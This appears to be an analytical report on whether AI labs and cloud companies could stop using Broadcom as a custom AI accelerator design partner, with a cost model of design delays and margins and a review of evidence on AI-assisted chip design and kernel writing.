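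Apple may be a Broadcom customer for AI chips. The Next Platform's *Broadcom May Become The Biggest Counterbalance To Nvidia* mentions rumours that Broadcom's two unnamed XPU customers are Apple and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If the rumour about Apple is right, Apple hired Broadcom for its AI server chip despite having more COT experience than any AI lab. It might have done so because the work is too hard, or because it needs too few of these chips to justify a full team of its own.

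Apple and Amazon both began by buying a team that had already worked together, and Tesla hired experienced designers from Apple. But Meta bought Rivos and then broke up the team, and Oppo had thousands of engineers, so having skilled engineers isn't enough. The clearest difference is that the successful companies had a product that needed new chips every year, whether or not the first ones were very good. Apple had the iPhone, Tesla had its cars and Amazon had its cloud servers. That steady demand paid for the engineers between projects and let them learn from several generations of chips.

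Google and Meta have that kind of steady demand too. OpenAI and Anthropic also have the demand, but they haven't spent ten years building simpler chips, so they would have to learn on accelerators that cost billions of dollars to deploy. This makes Tan's "many years" more plausible for the labs than for the hyperscalers.

### What the other design partners sell

Marvell is Broadcom's closest rival in the range of what it offers. According to TrendForce, it won its first custom order from AWS in 2021 and announced a collaboration with Meta in 2024. SiliconANGLE reported in March 2026 that Marvell had won a record number of custom chip projects in its latest fiscal year and had bought Celestial AI, which connects chips with light, and XConn, which makes network switches. Marvell is therefore assembling the same combination of chip design and networking that Tan calls Broadcom's advantage.

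Many of these projects are for smaller chips that sit around an accelerator, such as network cards. Borecraft's *Marvell wants the XPU socket and everything attached to it* counts 18 active custom programmes at Marvell but only about $1.5 billion of custom revenue in fiscal 2026. The company aims for more than $10 billion a year by fiscal 2029. Broadcom sold about $12 billion of XPUs in the quarter it reported in September.

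Alchip is smaller still, with revenue of $992 million in 2025, down 38% from the year before, according to BriefGlance's *Alchip Technologies Reports Mixed 2025 Results, Forecasts 2026 Growth on 3nm Expansion*. Broadcom's XPU business now takes in about that much in a week. The comparison exaggerates the difference in the work they do, because Broadcom's revenue includes expensive memory, and Alchip doesn't sell most of the Trainium3 chips it helps design. But Alchip did the layout and packaging for an accelerator that competes with Nvidia's on cost, so that work can't require Broadcom's scale.

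Alchip also helps with volume production, so a company worried about producing 100,000 chips can hire it for that, though Alchip would have far less influence with memory makers than Broadcom has. TrendForce reported that a 3-nanometre accelerator, probably Trainium3, for one of Alchip's North American customers reached mass production in May 2026.

GUC sells a similar service, and its affiliation with TSMC should help its customers deal with the foundry. TrendForce noted reports that GUC has won work on general processors for Google and Meta, but general processors are less demanding than accelerators. MediaTek also sells only part of Broadcom's service, as in its work on one version of Google's TPU.

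Customers can switch between these firms more easily than they can do without one. Amazon replaced Marvell with Alchip after one bad generation, and its programme recovered. But a new partner has to learn how the customer works, and switching between generations does little to protect a customer whose current partner fails halfway through a chip. Amazon escaped that problem with Trainium2 because Alchip was available.

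Amazon could soon compete with all of them. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS in December 2025 and now treats it as a separate business. Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). DIGITIMES's *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026) adds that Amazon will sell complete racks, as Google does with TPUs. An AI lab could then install Trainium in its own data centre without designing a chip or hiring a partner. If the lab did this instead of ordering from Broadcom, Broadcom would lose the business to a rival chip, but Tan's forecast about COT would still be correct.

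## When does it pay to drop a design partner?

A company that moves to customer-owned tooling (COT) no longer pays its partner's margin, which can come to several billion dollars for each gigawatt of chips. In return, it has to pay for engineers, licences, masks and respins. It may also lose yield and buying power, and if its chip is late, it goes without the computing in the meantime. For a company that installs G gigawatts of one chip:

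net gain = G × (margin avoided − extra production cost − months late × value of a month's computing) − fixed costs

All the terms in brackets are per gigawatt. Fixed costs don't depend on how many chips the company makes, so they matter less as the programme grows, while the cost of a delay rises with every gigawatt.

### What Broadcom earns on an accelerator

Broadcom publishes a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, for its whole chip division but not for accelerators alone. The division's margin was about 68% in March 2026, when Hock Tan assured investors that margins would not be affected. Analysts had expected them to narrow, according to Negi (2026).

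In June the chip margin was about 70%, but Broadcom forecast that its company-wide margin would fall from 77% to 74%. Kirsten Spears, then the chief financial officer, said this was because chips were growing faster than software. She added that TPUs and other custom chips had lower margins, while AI networking had "very rich margins", according to MarketBeat. By September the chip margin was 67% and the company-wide forecast was 73%. Her successor, Amie Thuener, attributed the decline to XPUs and the growing amount of memory in them. (Thuener first gave the chip margin as 76% and corrected it later in the call.)

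Tan's assurance has held up fairly well for chips alone. The September forecast implies a chip margin of about 66%, only two points lower than in March. The company-wide margin is falling mostly because software, which has a 94% margin, is becoming a smaller part of the business. Selling more memory can also lower the average without any price cut, because the 15% to 20% markup that Counterpoint Research reports on memory is a margin of only 13% to 17%.

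The June and September reports allow a rough estimate of the gross margin on XPUs. Between the two reports, quarterly chip revenue rose by $5.8 billion, almost all of it from XPUs, and gross profit rose by about $3.4 billion. That is 59 cents of gross profit for each extra dollar of revenue, give or take three cents for rounding. Bajarin puts the margin on the full-service business in the mid-50s. The margin may be lower where the customer does more of the design, since DIGITIMES reports that partners earn less on projects that don't include the core architecture. A range of 40% to 60% seems reasonable, and the example below uses 50%.

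### What a month of computing is worth

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia chips costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including replacing the chips as they age. If the chips last only three years, it costs $13 billion a year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) suggests that Anthropic's TPU contract might cost about $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

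A gigawatt can bring in much more revenue than Tan's $30 billion. In *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, Tunguz (2026) quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who put the cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt and said Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, which would be $50 billion per gigawatt. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* calculated only $21 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and about $12 billion for OpenAI in April 2026, by spreading their revenue over all their computing, including what they use for research.

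Revenue overstates the loss from a late chip because the company also postpones some of its spending. Subtracting Epoch AI's cost estimate from Anthropic's $21 billion leaves about $13 billion. The example uses $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Renting the same computing elsewhere would cost roughly the same amount.

### One gigawatt and five

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
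| Spending on accelerators | $15 billion per gigawatt | XPUs' 73% share of AI revenue, applied to the low end of Tan's $20–30 billion |
| Partner's margin | 50% | Middle of the range above |
| Fixed costs of one chip under COT | $1 billion | Twice the usual estimate for a design |
| Extra production cost under COT | 20% | A guess at the yield and buying power a newcomer loses |
| Value of computing | $1 billion per gigawatt per month | Estimated above |

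*Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (The Star, 2026) puts the cost of a design at half a billion dollars. Doubling that to $1 billion leaves room for SerDes licences, a production team and one or two respins. The doubled figure is probably generous, since Broadcom's entire chip division, which serves six XPU customers and sells many other products, had operating expenses of $1.2 billion in its third quarter.

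A gigawatt powers about 700,000 chips, so on these assumptions Broadcom earns around $11,000 per chip. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| | 1 gigawatt | 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin avoided | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Extra production cost | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Fixed costs | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Gain if the chip is on time** | **5.0** | **29.0** |
| Cost of a six-month delay | −6.0 | −30.0 |
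| **Gain if the chip is six months late** | **−1.0** | **−1.0** |

Fixed costs take 13% of the avoided margin at one gigawatt and less than 3% at five, but they matter much more for small programmes. With no delay, a company would need to make about 117,000 chips for COT to break even, slightly more than the 100,000 Tan used as his test.

Financially, Tan's December argument about where AI developers should put their resources is weak for a company that buys by the gigawatt. Even if the fixed costs doubled, the company would still gain $4 billion on one gigawatt by using COT. But a company can't always buy experienced engineers or its managers' attention, as Meta found with Rivos.

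Delay matters far more, because six months, about the time a respin takes, wipes out everything the company saves on each gigawatt. A larger programme doesn't help much, because more computing is waiting for the same late chip. The next table shows how much later than the partner's chip a COT chip can be before the company would have done better to stay with the partner.

| Assumptions | Break-even delay at 1 gigawatt | At 5 gigawatts |
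|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.0 months | 5.8 months |
| Partner's margin is 40% | 3.2 months | 4.0 months |
| Partner's margin is 60% | 6.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Accelerators cost $8.4 billion per gigawatt | 2.4 months | 3.2 months |
| Computing is worth $30 billion a year | 2.0 months | 2.3 months |
| GPUs fill the gap | 17 months | 19 months |

(The $8.4 billion is XPUs' share of the $11.5 billion per gigawatt that Broadcom's revenue forecasts imply.)

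A chip that arrives on time but is less efficient can cost a company as much as a late one. A company that is short of electricity, as Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is, loses 10% of the value of its computing if its chip does 10% less work per watt. At $12 billion per gigawatt a year, that comes to $6 billion over five years, as much as a six-month delay. The loss would be smaller if computing became cheaper over that time. This is a good argument for hiring the best available partner, but only if Broadcom's help makes the chip more efficient.

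### If GPUs can fill the gap

The last row of the table is so different because a company with spare GPUs can use them instead of leaving its data centre empty, so it loses only the extra cost of running on GPUs. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* puts the saving from avoiding Nvidia at up to 25%, while Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU costs Google about 44% less than a GB200. Applying these figures to Epoch AI's $8.5 billion gives an extra cost of roughly $0.2 billion to $0.3 billion per gigawatt per month. At the higher figure, a company whose COT chip was six months late would still gain $3.2 billion on one gigawatt and $20 billion on five.

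COT could then pay off even if the chip were more than a year late, which covers most of the 12-to-18-month lead that Harlan Sur thought Broadcom had. But this assumes the company can get the GPUs quickly and keep them in use after its own chip arrives. If it had to rent them for a few months instead, it would pay about $1 billion per gigawatt per month. Renting would still limit the losses of a lab that earns $30 billion a year from each gigawatt.

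During a shortage, GPUs may not be available at any reasonable price, so a design partner that delivers on time is worth a lot. If chips become easier to buy, a company whose COT programme fails will lose much less. The shortage therefore brings Broadcom orders and is also one of the main things discouraging its customers from leaving.

### Why customers bargain before they leave

A customer can get back some of Broadcom's margin by threatening to leave. Suppose a company buying five gigawatts of accelerators for $75 billion negotiates a 20% discount this way. It saves $15 billion without risking a delay. COT would save it $29 billion if the chip were on time, but lose it $1 billion if the chip were six months late. The company should choose COT only if it thinks the chip has a better than 53% chance of being on time. Few new chips work the first time, so most companies should take the discount.

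This discount would reduce Broadcom's margin on the chips from 50% to 37.5%, even if Broadcom lost no orders. But the threat has to be believable, and a second supplier makes it more believable. OpenAI's estimated 30% saving on Nvidia's chips suggests that a 20% discount is plausible.

The customer could also switch to a cheaper partner. The chips in the example cost $7.5 billion per gigawatt to produce. A partner with a 15% margin would charge $8.8 billion for them, saving the customer $6.2 billion of the $7.5 billion that Broadcom earns. Moving from that partner to full COT would save only another $1.3 billion per gigawatt, less than the $1.5 billion of extra production costs assumed for a newcomer. Dropping the cheaper partner therefore doesn't pay until the customer can manage production about as well as that partner does. The cheaper partner might also get worse yields or pay more for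 memory than Broadcom does, but these extra costs would have to be large before Broadcom became the better deal.

The companies' behaviour mostly fits the calculation. Amazon does much of the work on Trainium but still pays Alchip. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on Broadcom because they are short of computing power and have little experience with chips, so a delay would hurt them most. Google can divide its chips between two partners, and it reportedly buys its own memory for one of them, which saves money without requiring difficult design work. Bajarin expects large customers to keep outsourcing whatever is "scarce, risky, or time-sensitive" and to take back work when that lowers costs or gives them more control.

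Predictable volumes make it easier to drop a design partner. A company that installs five gigawatts a year could accept a $1 billion loss on a late first chip if it expected to gain $29 billion on each later one. A company can't count on those later gains if it might cancel the second chip, which may be one reason Meta has stayed with Broadcom.

### Will Broadcom's margins fall?

Several analysts expect pressure on Broadcom's margins. TrendForce's *Anthropic Emerges as Broadcom’s Mega-Client; Margin Challenges Ahead* (2025) raised the problem the day after Tan called customer tooling overblown. Bajarin thinks that customers will keep pushing for lower prices, and that full-service partners such as Broadcom will face the most pressure from customers bringing work in-house over the next two to three chip generations. That is roughly four to six years if each generation takes about two. DIGITIMES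 reports that rival chip design companies see high-volume custom chips as their only way to grow during the AI boom, and are unlikely to give them up even at lower margins.

Morningstar's *Broadcom* is more optimistic. It expects Google to use a second supplier for TPUs but Broadcom to keep most of the orders for at least five years. This doesn't really contradict Bajarin, because Broadcom could keep those orders by charging less. No analyst rated the shares a sell in November 2026 (Thoelcke, 2026, *Not One Analyst Rates Broadcom a Sell. What Are They Missing?*), but an analyst can expect lower margins and still like the shares if sales are doubling every year.

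Tan answers that investors should look at operating margin, which also counts the cost of engineers and administration, instead of gross margin. The figures supported him in September. The chip division's revenue had grown by 127% in a year and its operating expenses by only 22%, so its operating margin rose to 61%. This can't continue for long, though, because those expenses are already down to 6% of the division's revenue. Even if they fell to zero, they could offset only six more points of lost gross margin. The 20% discount in the example would lower Broadcom's gross margin by twice that much on the chips it applied to.

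## Does AI-assisted chip design shorten the wait?

Hock Tan's estimate of "many years" depends on chip expertise being slow to build. AI models can now do some of the work that a new team would otherwise have to learn or hire people for, and OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best models. There is good evidence that AI speeds up parts of the design and the software for the finished chip, but much less that it speeds up mass production, where Tan expects newcomers to struggle.

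### Logic design

Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, tested AI on BOOM, a processor core that researchers had been improving for more than a decade. They used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents looked for places where the core lost time, proposed changes, wrote the new logic and tested it. In less than a month, the agents made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of benchmarks, although the researchers had first spent many months building the system that directed the agents.

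The new core does 85% more work per clock tick and has a 27% faster clock. But the clock figure is for an old manufacturing process whose details are public. On a commercial 16-nanometre process, the new core's clock would be about 12% slower than the original's, so the new core would be about 1.6 times as fast overall. The agents couldn't correct this because foundries keep the details of advanced processes confidential, and the researchers weren't allowed to show them to the models. An AI lab might more easily get a foundry's permission because it can run its own model on its own computers.

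According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI's engineers used an internal AI model on a real accelerator and could still make major changes on the day they froze the logic. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI cut the area of the matrix engine by 10% and the area of the units that apply one operation to many numbers at once by 8%. OpenAI did not give the exact conditions behind these figures. If the two blocks take up half of the die, the saving is 4% to 5% of the whole chip. This is useful, and OpenAI says better arithmetic circuits let it fit more computing power on the chip, but it is a small part of what makes a chip competitive.

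ServeTheHome also mentions a 56% improvement over a human design in one multiplication circuit, but does not make clear whether this was in speed, power or area.

### Verification

Verification takes about half the time on a typical chip project, so AI could save the most time there. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent that built a small processor in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements. All three work for Verkor, the company that develops the agent. The agent ran test programs on its design and compared the results with those from Spike, an existing simulator for that type of processor. When one result was wrong, the agent traced the fault to instructions that the processor should have cancelled after a jump but carried out anyway. Verification engineers spend much of their time tracing faults like this.

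The agent could check its results against Spike, but the designers of a new accelerator have to write their own reference model. In Verkor's next project, which was closer to that situation, a later version of the agent spent 80 hours designing part of an inference accelerator (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026). The hardware rounded numbers slightly differently from the software it was supposed to match, so the agent had to investigate each mismatch in case it was a fault. Most were harmless, but the agent found a real error in a circuit that calculates exponentials.

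Slow simulation limited both projects. Verkor had so few servers that it could test a complete language model on the accelerator with only 64 tokens of text, while the requests in Jalapeño's benchmark had about 8,000. Towards the end of the Berkeley project, each round of changes took 41 hours, mostly for testing. A more capable model wouldn't shorten the testing much, but more servers would help, and AI companies can afford them.

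People are also still needed. The Berkeley researchers had to help with a few complex bugs, and Verkor found that human review was the main bottleneck. According to Futurum, Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, has described using hundreds of agents overnight to run checks, read the logs and adjust the design tools. He presented them as a way to multiply each engineer's output. If AI doubled the output of Anthropic's reported team of 15, the team would match 30 people. That is still fewer than the 40 OpenAI had in early 2025, when it also had Broadcom's help.

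It isn't clear yet that AI prevents respins. The researchers tested their three designs in simulation or on reprogrammable hardware, so nobody knows whether the first manufactured chips would have worked. Siemens found that first-silicon success fell between 2024 and 2026, while AI tools were spreading. Chips were also becoming more complex, so the decline doesn't show that the tools fail, but any benefit was too small to reverse the trend.

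### Physical design

Verkor's first agent also produced a complete layout for its processor, with a clock of 1.48 gigahertz. But the layout is a square only 70 micrometres wide, and a large accelerator die of 800 mm² could fit more than 160,000 of them. The agent also used a 7-nanometre design kit made for academic research, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do with a foundry's real manufacturing rules. Verkor estimates that its accelerator block would take up 5.7 mm² on a 16-nanometre process, less than 1% of a large die.

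The Berkeley project shows why designers can't leave physical design until the logic is finished. At first, the researchers asked the agents only for more work per clock tick. The agents did this partly by sending signals through more circuits in each tick, and in one version the clock had to run 2.5 times slower, which cancelled the gain. Once the researchers added clock speed to the goal, the agents nearly halved the longest delay in one version by switching off two features added in earlier rounds. An experienced designer would have expected this problem, but the agents could correct it once they had the right measurements.

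Agents can still lack judgement about which problems need a new design. Krishna and colleagues found that their agent sometimes proposed complicated changes to the logic when a simple change to the layout software's settings would have been enough. It also set some targets, such as clock speed, too high.

None of these projects included a SerDes or an advanced package, where the physics matters as much as the logic. Agents that are good at digital logic may also be good at these, but the projects didn't test that. For now, a newcomer would still have to license the SerDes and get help with the package.

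### Software for the finished chip

AI has made the most convincing progress with kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Engineers can run a new kernel, measure its speed and try again within minutes, but a change to the chip takes months to appear in a manufactured chip.

When OpenAI decided to run DeepSeek's model on Jalapeño, it had no kernels for the kind of attention calculation the model uses. Shan and colleagues report that Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool, then wrote efficient ones without help from the company's kernel engineers. At some settings, the chip's throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks. OpenAI says that AI-written kernels for selected parts of its GPT-OSS model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts, but it doesn't claim the same speedup for the whole model.

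Anthropic reports an even larger saving on a chip it did not design. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, the company claims that Claude reduced the software work for an AMD GPU from as much as 12 months to about three days. The claim covers only prompt processing for one model, and 12 months is the top of the range. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. These are the companies' own accounts, but two labs have had similar results on very different chips, and SemiAnalysis staff saw Jalapeño running the models.

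This removes a real obstacle to custom chips. Meta cancelled Olympus partly because of software, and software is still the biggest weakness of Amazon's Trainium3. But removing that obstacle doesn't do much to replace Broadcom, because customers mostly write this software themselves. It could even bring Broadcom more business, since a lab that can quickly move its models to a new chip has less reason to stay with Nvidia.

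### How much time could AI save?

Anthropic's engineers reportedly estimate that Claude can make chip design faster than the usual process at Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes gives no figure for the time saved and points out that the comparison relies on estimates of those companies' workflows instead of measured times from similar projects. TMTPost's *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计* adds that Anthropic presented the progress at a recent investor meeting, where it had an incentive to sound optimistic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) relays a social media comment suggesting that 15 people are enough if Claude handles the design. That conclusion is premature because Anthropic has not announced a finished chip.

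OpenAI's schedule gives a better idea of the possible saving. The table uses its actual dates up to tape-out and its plans after that.

| Stage | Jalapeño, months | If AI halved the design time | If design took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and planning | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Design to tape-out | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Tape-out to first deployment | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| First deployment to large volumes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
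| **Total** | **41** | **36.5** | **32** |

Halving the design time would shorten the whole project by only 11%, and instant design would shorten it by 22%. The nine-month design time in the table already reflects help from AI, but nobody has published an estimate of how long the design would have taken without it. OpenAI credits AI along with Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams.

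Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip arrives faster than its first, Jalapeño. In September 2026, Tan said the second chip was approaching tape-out, ten months after Jalapeño had reached that stage. OpenAI hasn't said when it started the second chip, so the ten-month gap doesn't show whether the design went faster.

AI could save more time for a company that wants to work alone under customer-owned tooling (COT), because such a company may need two generations of chips to become reliable, or six to eight years by the earlier estimate. If AI halved the two years each generation takes to reach tape-out, the total would be four to six years. No company has yet shown a saving that large on a complete accelerator.

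### Broadcom has the tools too

Tan said in September 2026 that about 15,000 of Broadcom's 30,000 engineers were helping to evaluate AI tools. He expects the tools to improve quality and reduce respins, but not to reduce the number of engineers Broadcom needs. Ho goes further and says AI makes chip design faster, cheaper and better. Both have a commercial interest in their positions, because OpenAI sells the tools and Broadcom would find it harder to justify its prices if customers thought a small team with a good model could do the same work.

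If Tan is right that AI's main benefit is fewer respins, newcomers should gain more from AI than Broadcom does. He says Broadcom already takes Google's TPUs to production without respins, so it has little room to improve. A new team will probably need at least one respin, and avoiding it would save about six months.

Established companies can use the same methods. The Berkeley agents ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which other companies can pay to use. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an agent that tunes kernels for AMD's GPUs. Broadcom also has records of what went wrong on many earlier chips, which could help its engineers direct the agents. The labs can use their newest models before anyone else, but they have far fewer past chips to learn from.

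Even if AI speeds up chip design equally with and without Broadcom, it can make leaving Broadcom more attractive. Suppose a company needs 24 months to reach tape-out alone and 16 with Broadcom. If AI halves both figures, the delay from working alone falls from eight months to four. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, COT paid off if the chip was less than five months late, so AI could make COT worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. This assumes that the company loses no further time in production.

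### What still depends on the factory

About six months passed between Jalapeño's tape-out and the first tests of finished chips, while the foundry and its suppliers made and packaged them. A better model at OpenAI would not have sped up that manufacturing, and it cannot add HBM or packaging capacity, which Futurum expects to limit deployment more than design does. Shan and colleagues also expect OpenAI's remaining problems to be mostly about hardware, such as how many chips it can get and how reliably it can run them.

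Faster design could make the shortage worse. If more companies can finish a chip design, more will compete for the same wafers, memory and packaging, and the supplies Broadcom has reserved will become more valuable.

Learning from volume production is harder to rule out as a cause of delay. AI could help engineers find patterns in test results and trace the causes of low yield, so they need fewer wafers to solve each problem. But they still have to make those wafers, and some faults appear only after thousands of chips have run for months. OpenAI credits AI with helping to design the chip and get the first samples working, but doesn't mention improved yield. Anthropic is also looking for engineers with production experience, which suggests it doesn't expect Claude to replace them yet.

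The evidence therefore indicates that AI shortens the wait mainly if Tan's claim means that AI companies cannot design competitive chips. Jalapeño suggests that a lab with a strong partner can already design one on its first attempt, and AI should help other labs do the same. If the claim means that AI companies cannot mass-produce chips without a design partner, AI might save a newcomer up to two years by getting two generations of chips to tape-out sooner, but there is no good evidence yet that it shortens the two to four years those chips would then take to reach volume production.
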